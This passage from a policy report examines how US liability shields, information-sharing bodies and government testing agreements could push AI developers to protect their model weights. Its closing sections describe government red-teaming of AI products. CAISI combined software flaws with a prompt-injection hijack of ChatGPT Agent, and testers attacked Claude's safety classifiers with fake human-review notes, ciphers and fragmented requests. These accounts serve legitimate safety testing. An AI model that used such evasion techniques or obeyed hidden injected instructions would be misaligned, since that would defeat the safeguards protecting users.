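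Firms were slow to join. DHS had expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 it had received 19 complete ones and approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). It approved three technologies that year, 46 in 2005 and 84 in 2006, according to Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007). The total passed 1,000 after about 15 years, HSToday reported. Recent approvals listed in DHS's *Approved Technologies* include baseball and football stadiums, bomb-sniffing dogs, vehicle barriers and a system for tracking drones.

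The first SAFETY Act certifications for purely cybersecurity products came later, in 2015, and went to the security company FireEye, according to Pillsbury's *DHS Breaks New Ground with Issuance of SAFETY Act Certifications*. In 2018 the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth announced that it had helped an electric utility obtain certification for its company-wide cybersecurity program. That utility is the closest precedent for an AI developer because it won protection for how it secures itself, not for something it sells.

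### After the Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, a gunman firing from the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas killed 58 people at an outdoor concert. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had no SAFETY Act approval, but Contemporary Services Corporation, which provided security at the concert, had both designation and certification. In July 2018, MGM sued more than a thousand victims in eight states, seeking rulings that it was not liable to them, according to The Nevada Independent's *Liability and an obscure law*.

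MGM argued that the act allows suits only against the seller of an approved technology, so victims could not sue the seller's customers. The argument also required the shooting to be an "act of terrorism." The act's definition does not mention a political motive, but the secretary of homeland security must determine that an act meets it. The secretary had not done so, so MGM claimed that a judge could decide instead. DHS responded with a notice that the authority belonged to the secretary (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*).

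According to its lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, MGM announced a settlement in October 2019, before the victims' lawyers could demand its internal documents. A judge approved the $800 million deal a year later. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reported that insurers paid $751 million and that MGM, which did not acknowledge liability, paid $49 million, about 6 percent.

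This was apparently the first attempt to use the act as a defense, and the settlement left the main legal questions open. It is also unclear whether the threat of immunity lowered what the victims received. For a firm deciding whether to apply, the case showed that the protection can depend on what a political appointee decides after the attack.

An AI developer would be less certain of protection. Finch (2015), a lawyer who has written on the act, told a House committee that cyberattacks can qualify. But the definition requires methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or "other loss" to Americans or their institutions, and a spy service's quiet copying of a model fits that poorly. A later attack using the stolen model might fit better, but the developer would then have to show that its security program had been a defense against that attack, which happened somewhere else.

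### Sharing threat information without being sued

A firm that finds an intruder in its network may hesitate to warn others because the records it shares might contain customers' personal data, sharing information with competitors might look like collusion, and a regulator might use the report against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these concerns.

The act lets private companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. An indicator might be the address of a hostile server or a description of the flaw an attacker used. Companies may also share defensive measures, such as a software rule that blocks the attacker. Nobody can successfully sue a company that follows the act's rules for sharing or receiving this information, or for monitoring its own network for security. Competitors may exchange this information without violating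 antitrust law, but they still may not fix prices.

The company must first remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. To gain immunity for sharing with the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by DHS. It may also call the FBI directly, but this does not normally give it the same immunity.

The immunity does not cover the break-in itself. If a thief copies patients' records, the patients can still sue the hospital for poor security, even if it warned everyone within the hour. The act therefore rewards firms for sharing information, which they can do without improving their own defenses.

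### Keeping submissions secret

Companies that tell the government about their weaknesses want to know who will see that information. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the government may not release shared cyber threat indicators under federal or state public-records laws. Regulators generally may not use the indicators to take enforcement action against the company that shared them, but may use them to inform new rules on information systems.

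The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects a wider range of material, including what owners tell CISA's visiting advisers. A company must submit the information voluntarily and attach a statement asking for protection. Officials then cannot release it under public-records laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

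The protection covers only the submission, so a regulator or plaintiff who learns of the same weakness independently can still use that information. Without this limit, a company could shield evidence from regulators and plaintiffs by submitting it to the government.

AI developers would probably value this protection, and the testing framework created by Executive Order 14409 is already confidential. But the 2002 law covers critical infrastructure, so a developer would have to show that its research systems qualify.

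### Falling participation and repeated lapses

In 2016 DHS opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets computers exchange cyber threat indicators automatically. The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that participation had fallen in 2022 to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped 93 percent since 2020. Sharing fell partly because an important federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supplied data.

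The legal protection did not change during those years, so it cannot explain the fall. Immunity removes one reason not to share, but firms also need to find the service useful. The number of indicators is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since one timely warning can help more than a million outdated addresses.

Congress gave the 2015 act a ten-year life, which ended in September 2025. The act lapsed during that fall's government shutdown and again briefly in early 2026, before Congress extended it through September 30, 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The Senate passed a stopgap funding bill in August that extended the act to December 11, and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*. The act was therefore still in force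 in November 2026.

Rand Paul, whose objection ended the chemical security rules, is also blocking a long-term renewal of this law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he wants to add a ban on government pressure over speech on social media. The House included an extension through 2035 in its version of the annual defense bill, and 35 business associations asked negotiators on November 1 to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). If the negotiators drop it, the renewal may be left to the new Congress that convenes in January.

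The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Existing members may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, so their behavior does not show what a permanent expiry would do. Business groups were more worried, arguing in a July letter that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with AI.

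### State safe harbors

Several states protect firms from some of the consequences of a breach. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, was the first of these laws. A company sued over the theft of personal or similarly sensitive information can defeat a negligence claim by showing that it had and followed a written security program designed to reasonably conform to a recognized framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework qualifies, as do the 110 requirements the Pentagon imposes on its suppliers. When a framework is revised, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

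A company raises Ohio's legal defense after someone sues and has to prove that it qualifies. It does not need to register or pass an inspection beforehand. This makes the program nearly free to run, but Ohio has no list of participating firms and so cannot easily tell how much the law has improved security.

Other states offer different protections. Utah's 2021 law resembles Ohio's but denies the defense to a company that knew of a threat and failed to act in reasonable time. Connecticut protects a qualifying company only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Texas did much the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee's 2024 law restricts class actions over cyber incidents except in cases of gross negligence or worse. It protects companies whether or not they have a security program, so it gives them no reason to adopt one.

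These laws mainly concern stolen personal data. They would usually not cover a developer whose model weights were stolen, unless the thieves also took customers' records.

### What should a firm have to do?

A government can give legal protection to any firm that joins a program, to any firm that meets a standard, or only to firms that have proved compliance in advance. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closest to the first model, since taking part is enough. Ohio protects firms that meet a standard, but they don't have to prove compliance until after a breach. The SAFETY Act requires a review before it grants protection.

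Suppose an AI developer with ordinary security faces a 10 percent chance each year that thieves will steal its model and use it to attack hospitals, which would then sue for $1 billion. Strong security would lower the chance to 6 percent but cost an extra $70 million a year. The hospitals would always win unless the law protected the developer. The theft would also give a rival state the model, harming the country in a way for which nobody could sue.

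| How the firm earns protection | Yearly cost with ordinary security | Yearly cost with strong security | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection available | $100 million | $130 million | Ordinary |
| Joining a program for $1 million | $1 million | $71 million | Ordinary |
| Meeting a standard, judged in court after a breach | $55 million | $76 million | Ordinary, with good paperwork |
| Passing a $5 million inspection every year | $100 million | $75 million | Strong |

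Legal protection for joining removes all the pressure the hospitals could exert and gives the public nothing in return. Under the standard, the result depends on how accurately the court judges a firm's program. The table assumes that a firm can spend $5 million on impressive documents that mislead the court half the time, and that the court wrongly rejects a strong program one time in ten. If the documents misled the court less than about 29 percent of the time, the firm would do better to pay for a strong program. Inspection in advance removes the uncertainty about how the court will rule, provided the inspectors are good.

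Even then, the hospitals lose, because thefts still happen 6 percent of the time and the victims recover nothing. A liability cap like the one in the SAFETY Act would compensate them in part. If the cap were $200 million, the hospitals would recover a fifth of their losses, and the firm's expected cost with strong security would rise to $87 million, which is still below $100 million.

The offer also cannot be worth more to the firm than the liability it removes. If the hospitals could win only one case in five, a firm with ordinary security would expect to pay $20 million a year, so immunity would not persuade it to spend $70 million.

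### Does immunity weaken security?

Robert Rabin, a Stanford tort law expert, thought it "inconceivable" that Congress had intended an immunity as broad as MGM claimed, The Nevada Independent reported. A legal scholar writing in The Conversation warned that a win for MGM would change the duties that hotels and concert venues owe to their patrons. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a safe harbor in 2024 out of the same worry. It would have protected companies that only substantially complied with a standard, which he thought would encourage them to do the minimum.

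Defenders answer that firms must improve to qualify. Venable's *The SAFETY Act As Important a Tool as Ever* (2018) describes applicants that tightened hiring requirements, expanded training and introduced quality controls. Venable is a law firm that works in this field, but the claim is plausible because companies often find gaps in their procedures when they have to document them. It is less clear how much improvement DHS can demand. The department has adopted no standards for judging applications, does not take samples of the technology, and relies largely on data that applicants supply. According to a notice on the program's website, a growing number of applications contain too little information to evaluate.

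A better reply is that a government may give up less by granting immunity than the objectors fear, because lawsuits are a weak source of pressure in this field. A theft has to be discovered before anyone can sue over it, and a victim may never learn that the software used against it ran on a stolen model. Insurance weakens the pressure further; MGM, for example, paid 6 percent of its own settlement. But if developers have little to fear from lawsuits, they have little reason to accept slower research in exchange for immunity.

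### Offers to AI developers

No American law appears to offer AI developers immunity in return for protecting their model weights. Existing programs apply to them only in limited ways. In 2026 DHS gave a test-stage SAFETY Act designation to a video surveillance product that uses AI, according to Biometric Update, but the designation covers the use of AI as a security tool rather than the protection of AI models. *Additional Liability Protections Are Needed Against Cyberthreats* (Finch, 2021) proposes amending the SAFETY Act and the 2015 act so that their incentives apply more directly to cybersecurity tools. Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical security, suggested offering SAFETY Act protection to plants that join the voluntary ChemLock program, and a similar offer could in principle be made to AI developers.

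The House bill to renew the 2015 act would add a definition of AI and update the sharing procedures. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants an updated law to cover distillation, the copying of models by querying them. A clearer rule would help developers share information about suspicious accounts without worrying about antitrust law, though it would do little to protect model weights.

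Broader proposals mostly concern harm done by people who lawfully obtained a model from its developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish technical information about their models from some suits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who rely on AI. The bill has not become law. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed, would shield developers from liability for some of the worst disasters if they published safety and security reports and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Both bills reward developers for publishing information, which a developer with poor security could easily do.

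Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a stricter exchange in 2025. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a California bill introduced that year, was similar but stalled. Either plan could make SL4 security a condition of certification, with inspectors testing it before the company gained legal protection.

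How much developers would accept in exchange for legal protection depends on what they would otherwise owe after a theft, which no court has settled. A developer could argue that the thief and the attacker caused the harm. A legislature could make immunity more valuable by first creating a clear liability. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to protect them from unauthorized access and let the attorney general sue developers that failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Had he signed it, the state could have offered relief from those suits to developers that proved their security was strong.

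## Sector councils and information-sharing bodies

Companies that are legally protected when they share information about attackers still need someone to share it with. Since the late 1990s, the United States has set up standing bodies for this, which firms join voluntarily. The value of these bodies depends on what members are willing to tell each other and the government.

### Who meets whom

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and chemicals, and gives each one a lead agency. Leading operators and trade associations in a sector form a sector coordinating council. The federal, state and local agencies that oversee or assist them form a matching government council. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006) listed planning, coordination and the implementation of security programs among their joint activities.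 The councils can recommend security measures but cannot require any company to adopt them.

Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, do more of the daily work than the sector councils. President Clinton called for them in a 1998 directive, and the banks opened theirs the next year. Most are nonprofits that rely largely on members' dues. A member that spots a hostile server reports it to the center, whose analysts can remove the member's name and warn the other members. The electricity center is unusual because it belongs to NERC, which also enforces the grid's reliability rules. NERC keeps the center's staff apart from its enforcement staff so that a utility can report an intrusion without handing evidence to its auditors.

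CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 to work with companies that see a large share of the world's internet traffic, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. By October 2024 the collaborative had more than 300 participating organizations, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2024). Companies and officials exchange signs of suspicious activity and write joint warnings and response plans. CISA tells prospective members that the collaborative is not a policy forum and that joining does not affect their chances of winning federal contracts.

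The National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center serves companies that have a Pentagon contract or handle nonpublic defense information. It shares intelligence and offers free services, including one that blocks a firm's computers from connecting to known malicious internet addresses. A small supplier can use this service without hiring anyone. The firm's contract sets its security duties, and the center adds none.

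| Body | Who takes part | What firms receive | What the government receives | Duty to improve security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector councils | Large operators, trade associations, agencies | Briefings, a say in plans | Advice, knowledge of the sector | None |
| Sharing centers | Dues-paying firms in one sector | Alerts, analysis, anonymous reports from peers | Whatever members allow the center to pass on | None |
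| JCDC | Technology and security firms, operators, agencies | Early warnings, joint plans | Signs of attacks on private networks | None |
| NSA center | Defense firms | Intelligence, free protective services | A view of attacks on defense suppliers | None beyond the firm's contract |

### Warnings that no regulator could compel

A law that requires companies to report break-ins can hardly require them to report suspicions. An engineer who notices something odd may tell a trusted colleague at another firm long before it meets any legal definition of an incident. This trust also speeds up warnings. An information-sharing center can alert its members within hours, whereas the TSA took almost three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack to issue its first directive, which was fast for a government.

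In December 2020, the security company FireEye found that spies had entered its network through an update to software made by SolarWinds. The same update had opened the networks of several federal departments, which had not noticed. FireEye published the technical details that let others find the intruders, which no regulator had known to ask for. The episode shows the value of openness, but it is weaker evidence for sector councils and information-sharing centers, which are meant to make such openness routine, because FireEye acted without them.

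The firm that reports pays the cost, and the other members get the benefit. Suppose a report costs a company $50,000 in staff time and legal review and saves each of 20 other members $10,000. The group gains $150,000 overall, but the reporting company loses $50,000. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analyzed this problem in 2003, when the sharing centers were new. In their model, firms that share information spend less on their own security, although the group can still end up safer. Without some further incentive, each firm does best by taking others' information and withholding its own.

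In June 2018 Nextgov reported that about 190 organizations outside the federal government were receiving data from Automated Indicator Sharing, the free DHS service for exchanging data about attackers, but only six were supplying any. Some of the organizations that supplied nothing were probably not free riders. A small water utility with no security staff has little to report, and the system may exist to warn such organizations. But a body with so few contributors depends heavily on them, and if they stop sharing, it can lose most of its value while its membership hardly changes.

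### What evaluators could measure

GAO has tried to find out whether sector partnerships change what companies do. It asked the lead agencies whether they knew how widely firms had adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which the partnerships promoted. In February 2022, GAO reported that agencies had determined this for only three of the 16 sectors, by comparing surveys and technical assessments with the framework. They had taken first steps in four more sectors and none in the other nine. Officials cited obstacles including the framework's voluntary nature and the lack of any measure of improvement across a whole sector.

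The same review contains one of the few measures of results. The EPA found that 146 water utilities increased their use of recommended controls by about 32 percent after requesting and receiving its free assessments. This is better evidence than a count of meetings, but the 146 were volunteers from among about 50,000 community water systems, and the figure measures protections in place, not attacks prevented. Because the EPA assessed utilities individually, a service much like that of CISA's advisers, the improvement is also little evidence of what the councils achieve. The agencies could not identify any improvements for 11 sectors.

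In 2023, some 25 years after Clinton's directive, the government still had no settled way to tell whether threat sharing worked. GAO recommended that year that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director choose outcome measures for the sharing projects in the national cybersecurity strategy. The office agreed that such measures were missing but rejected the recommendation. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the government had the right mix of central and sector-by-sector sharing.

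Neither GAO nor the DHS inspector general appears to have published a review devoted to the JCDC. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* describes joint alerts, response playbooks and comments from hundreds of participants on software security guidance. Some of these activities were probably useful, but the document does not indicate how many intrusions they stopped or shortened.

Outside opinion was mixed by 2024. In May, OODA Loop reported that technology officials at the Treasury and Veterans Affairs departments had called the collaborative promising but immature. In June, CISA's advisory committee asked for clearer membership rules and more focus on operations, according to CyberMaterial. A House bill would have required a charter and performance measures, but it did not become law. Five outside security professionals who took part told Politico that they and many colleagues had pulled back, which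 Politico attributed to far-right pressure on CISA. Five accounts cannot show how common this was, but if the five were among the active contributors, their loss would matter more than a similar drop in a trade association's membership.

Xander Bouwman and colleagues in the Netherlands and Belgium studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members. They reported in 2022 that the group's list of dangerous websites mostly repeated what industry sources already supplied. Members' own submissions often failed the coalition's automatic quality checks, and less than 4 percent of the list concerned COVID-19. That small part was valuable because existing detection systems already covered only 25 percent of it, compared with 58 percent of the whole list. A sharing body is therefore most useful when its members see threats that commercial services miss, and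 a long list of indicators may contain little that is new.

The coalition was temporary and open to volunteers, so its results may not apply to a center with paid analysts and vetted members. Researchers could also test such a center by sending a warning through it and comparing how quickly members and similar nonmembers fixed the flaw, since many software flaws are visible from the internet.

### The end of the advisory council

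The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires officials who want joint advice from a group of companies to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public and release its records. A meeting about the weak points of the power grid cannot be held under those rules. The Homeland Security Act lets the DHS secretary exempt a committee, and in 2006 the department used that power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CIPAC was mainly a legal arrangement that let sector councils and their government counterparts meet in private.

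CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) announced that DHS had renewed CIPAC's charter in November 2024. Four months later, Secretary Kristi Noem ordered the council disbanded, while CISA tried to keep some form of coordination going, according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. The department gave little explanation beyond saying that the council was too inflexible for modern threats.

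Individual companies could still call an official, because the 1972 law applies to advisory groups. But several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government once the protection was gone, Smart Cities Dive reported. Staff cuts at CISA weakened cooperation further. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, a witness named Montgomery said that without CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, which had supported the councils, the agency could not set up sharing agreements or work with the sectors, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026).

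Some large firms built a substitute. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026 to work on risks their sectors share, according to CyberMaterial. Companies of that size can organize themselves, but a rural water utility is less likely to have staff to send to such a group.

On July 1, 2026, almost 16 months after CIPAC ended, DHS replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds councils for regions, for problems that cross sectors, and for industries that span several sectors. DHS set it up for two years and can renew it.

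Industry welcomed ANCHOR-CI as a replacement for CIPAC, but not all of its terms. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's information-sharing center, said executives had relied on CIPAC's legal protections to discuss weaknesses frankly, and Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Murray, who used to run CISA's chemical security office, writes that sector councils had largely governed themselves, whereas CISA must now approve each council, its members and its leaders. Rules on meetings, ethics and records had not yet been issued. Murray now runs a cross-sector body that would like a role in the new system, but her worry is reasonable, because companies may speak less freely when the government approves the members.

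The industry councils are the most interesting change for AI developers. Murray notes that data center operators and advanced technology firms did not clearly belong to any of the 16 sectors. An industry council, if CISA approved one, could give frontier developers a private place to meet officials, but it would set no duties.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the July alliance

AI developers already have their own information-sharing body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts at unauthorized access, and worrying new capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese companies'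 attempts at distillation.

The forum publishes papers on safety and security practice, including a 2024 brief on basic security measures. It does not appear to have published how many warnings its members exchange, who sends them or what anyone did in response. A yearly count of warnings by type would reveal little to a spy, even though there are good reasons to keep the warnings themselves secret. Without such a count, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement is in daily use or whether one or two companies do most of the reporting.

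A group this small has some advantages over a sector with thousands of firms. Each member can see who is contributing and withhold information from those who aren't. The same spy services probably target all of them, so a warning from one is likely to be relevant to the rest. But the members are direct rivals, so a company that admits an intruder reached its research servers gives competitors something to tell customers and investors. That harms the company much more than the work of writing a report.

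The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on July 27, 2026, promotes open models, whose weights anyone can download, as tools for defenders. W.Media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face among the founding members, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia promises work on finding and fixing software flaws. At the launch it released NOOA, an open-source framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

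The alliance also lobbies. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities." Its tools may make software safer, including the software developers use to run their models. But the alliance was formed to promote publishing model weights, so it is unlikely to work out how to protect weights from theft.

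An older group, the Coalition for Secure AI, has closer ties to the frontier companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were among its founders in July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). But it focuses on how businesses can secure the AI applications they use, rather than how a developer can keep out a foreign state.

### Gold Eagle

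Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find faster than people can fix. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found 10,000 significant flaws in a month of screening (TechTarget, *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*).

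A company or researcher whose AI tools find a software flaw can report it to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports and discards duplicates. If the flaw meets the government's criteria, a case opens in VINCE, the existing system in which CISA, the finder and the software's maker agree on a repair and a publication date, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle is also supposed to tell infrastructure owners which repairs matter most. Reporting is voluntary, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

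The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but it named no participating companies and gave no figures. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other omissions from the announcement, including who would see the findings, how long they would stay secret, and whether software makers and infrastructure owners would commit to repairs. CISA released the software for handling reports in August. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* confirms that the water sector's existing information-sharing center takes part and plans to pass useful findings to its members.

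Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organizations decide what to repair first. Companies' main concern is where their reports will go. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that firms may hesitate to disclose flaws that have no fix yet unless they know what protection they will get. Banks have more reason to worry because the Treasury, which helps run Gold Eagle, had promised to keep their security scan results private and away from regulators. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned in American Banker against sharing flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data."

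The 2015 information-sharing act may cover some of these reports, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, advises companies to ask counsel whether it does. The alert also suggests that contracts with Gold Eagle could fill the gaps.

Gold Eagle could help protect model weights indirectly. State attackers rely on flaws that nobody else knows about, and each flaw that the clearinghouse finds and a software maker repairs removes one way into a developer's network. But a central store of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, as one security executive told TechTarget. The clearinghouse does not ask AI developers how well they guard their own models.

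The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on October 22 by Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, would have NIST work with industry on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk. It would also create a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure owners to write standards for using AI in defense. NIST would have 180 days to begin, and would have to publish the roundtable's standards within a year of setting it up. NIST would have to publish the distillation standards within a year of completing them, but the bill sets no deadline for completion. The bill also does not require measuring how many developers adopt the distillation standards, the same omission that left GAO unable to learn who was using NIST's earlier framework.

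## Government testing agreements and the security of shared AI models

Unlike these sharing bodies, testing agreements give officials access to unreleased AI models. That access makes the agreements the closest working partnership between governments and frontier AI developers. It also creates a security problem, because each person or computer with access to a model is another way it can leak.

### From two developers to five

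On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do, and courts often treat them as unenforceable. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would study how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and work closely with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, to suggest ways to make them safer.

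The Trump administration renamed the American body CAISI in June 2025, but it still mainly tested models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

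CAISI may evaluate these companies' models before and after release and do research with the developers. Staff from other agencies may take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators learn little about how much a model could help someone make a nerve agent if the version they test refuses the question. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and mentions no power to block a release or order a fix.

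By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total also includes tests done after release, and several could concern the same model, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model early enough for its findings to affect the launch.

The government pays its own testers, and the developer bears the cost of preparing special versions of its models and explaining its safeguards. In return, the developer gets free testing by national security specialists. It may also gain politically. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for federal testing led by a stronger CAISI within a single national regime, which would presumably suit the company better than a different law in each state. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) thought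 that joining also stimulates demand for security products, though his employer sells them.

NIST has announced no penalty for leaving a testing agreement. The May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Talks with three companies must have begun earlier, so those reports alone cannot explain the agreements. The prospect of a mandatory requirement weakened in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides that its section on testing does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for AI models.

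CAISI is a small and unsettled partner. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told AP that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still has no permanent basis in law.

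In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the American center had stopped publishing its findings. Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell what the agreements have changed since 2025, the last year for which the companies and both governments described results in any detail.

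### What the testers found in 2025

CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, which customers already had.

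UK AISI also worked with OpenAI to make ChatGPT harder to misuse for making biological weapons. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. OpenAI strengthened its defenses after each round, and the testers tried again. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its software, its rule enforcement and the training of the filters that screen conversations. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

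The two institutes attacked the classifiers that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They added false notes saying that a human had already reviewed a request, disguised harmful requests with ciphers, and broke them into innocent-looking fragments. Anthropic patched most of these weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak exposed a deeper problem that led the company to fundamentally restructure its safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

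The companies chose which findings to publish, and they had an interest in looking responsive. The US and UK governments endorsed their accounts in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Nobody has published a list of findings that the companies declined to act on. Still, the flaws they reported were real, and company engineers had missed them.

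Most of the repairs were also in the companies' commercial interest. A company that sells an AI agent loses customers if strangers can take over their accounts, so it has good reason to spend a day fixing the problem. Restructuring Anthropic's safeguards was probably the most expensive change, but it also protected a product the company was about to sell. These results therefore show that firms will accept free expert criticism, as CISA's advisers to infrastructure owners had already found, but not that a testing agreement can get a firm to accept a lasting slowdown.

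The published findings also all concern what people can do with a model through the developer's service, not whether a spy could copy the weights from the developer's servers. A company could therefore fix every flaw its government testers reported and remain at SL2.

### Three ways to share a model

Developers gave the 2025 testers much more access than ordinary users have. OpenAI supplied UK AISI with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied live classifier scores, along with documents listing known weaknesses and the exact requests its models should refuse. Anyone who stole those documents would have a guide to evading the safeguards without needing to steal a model.

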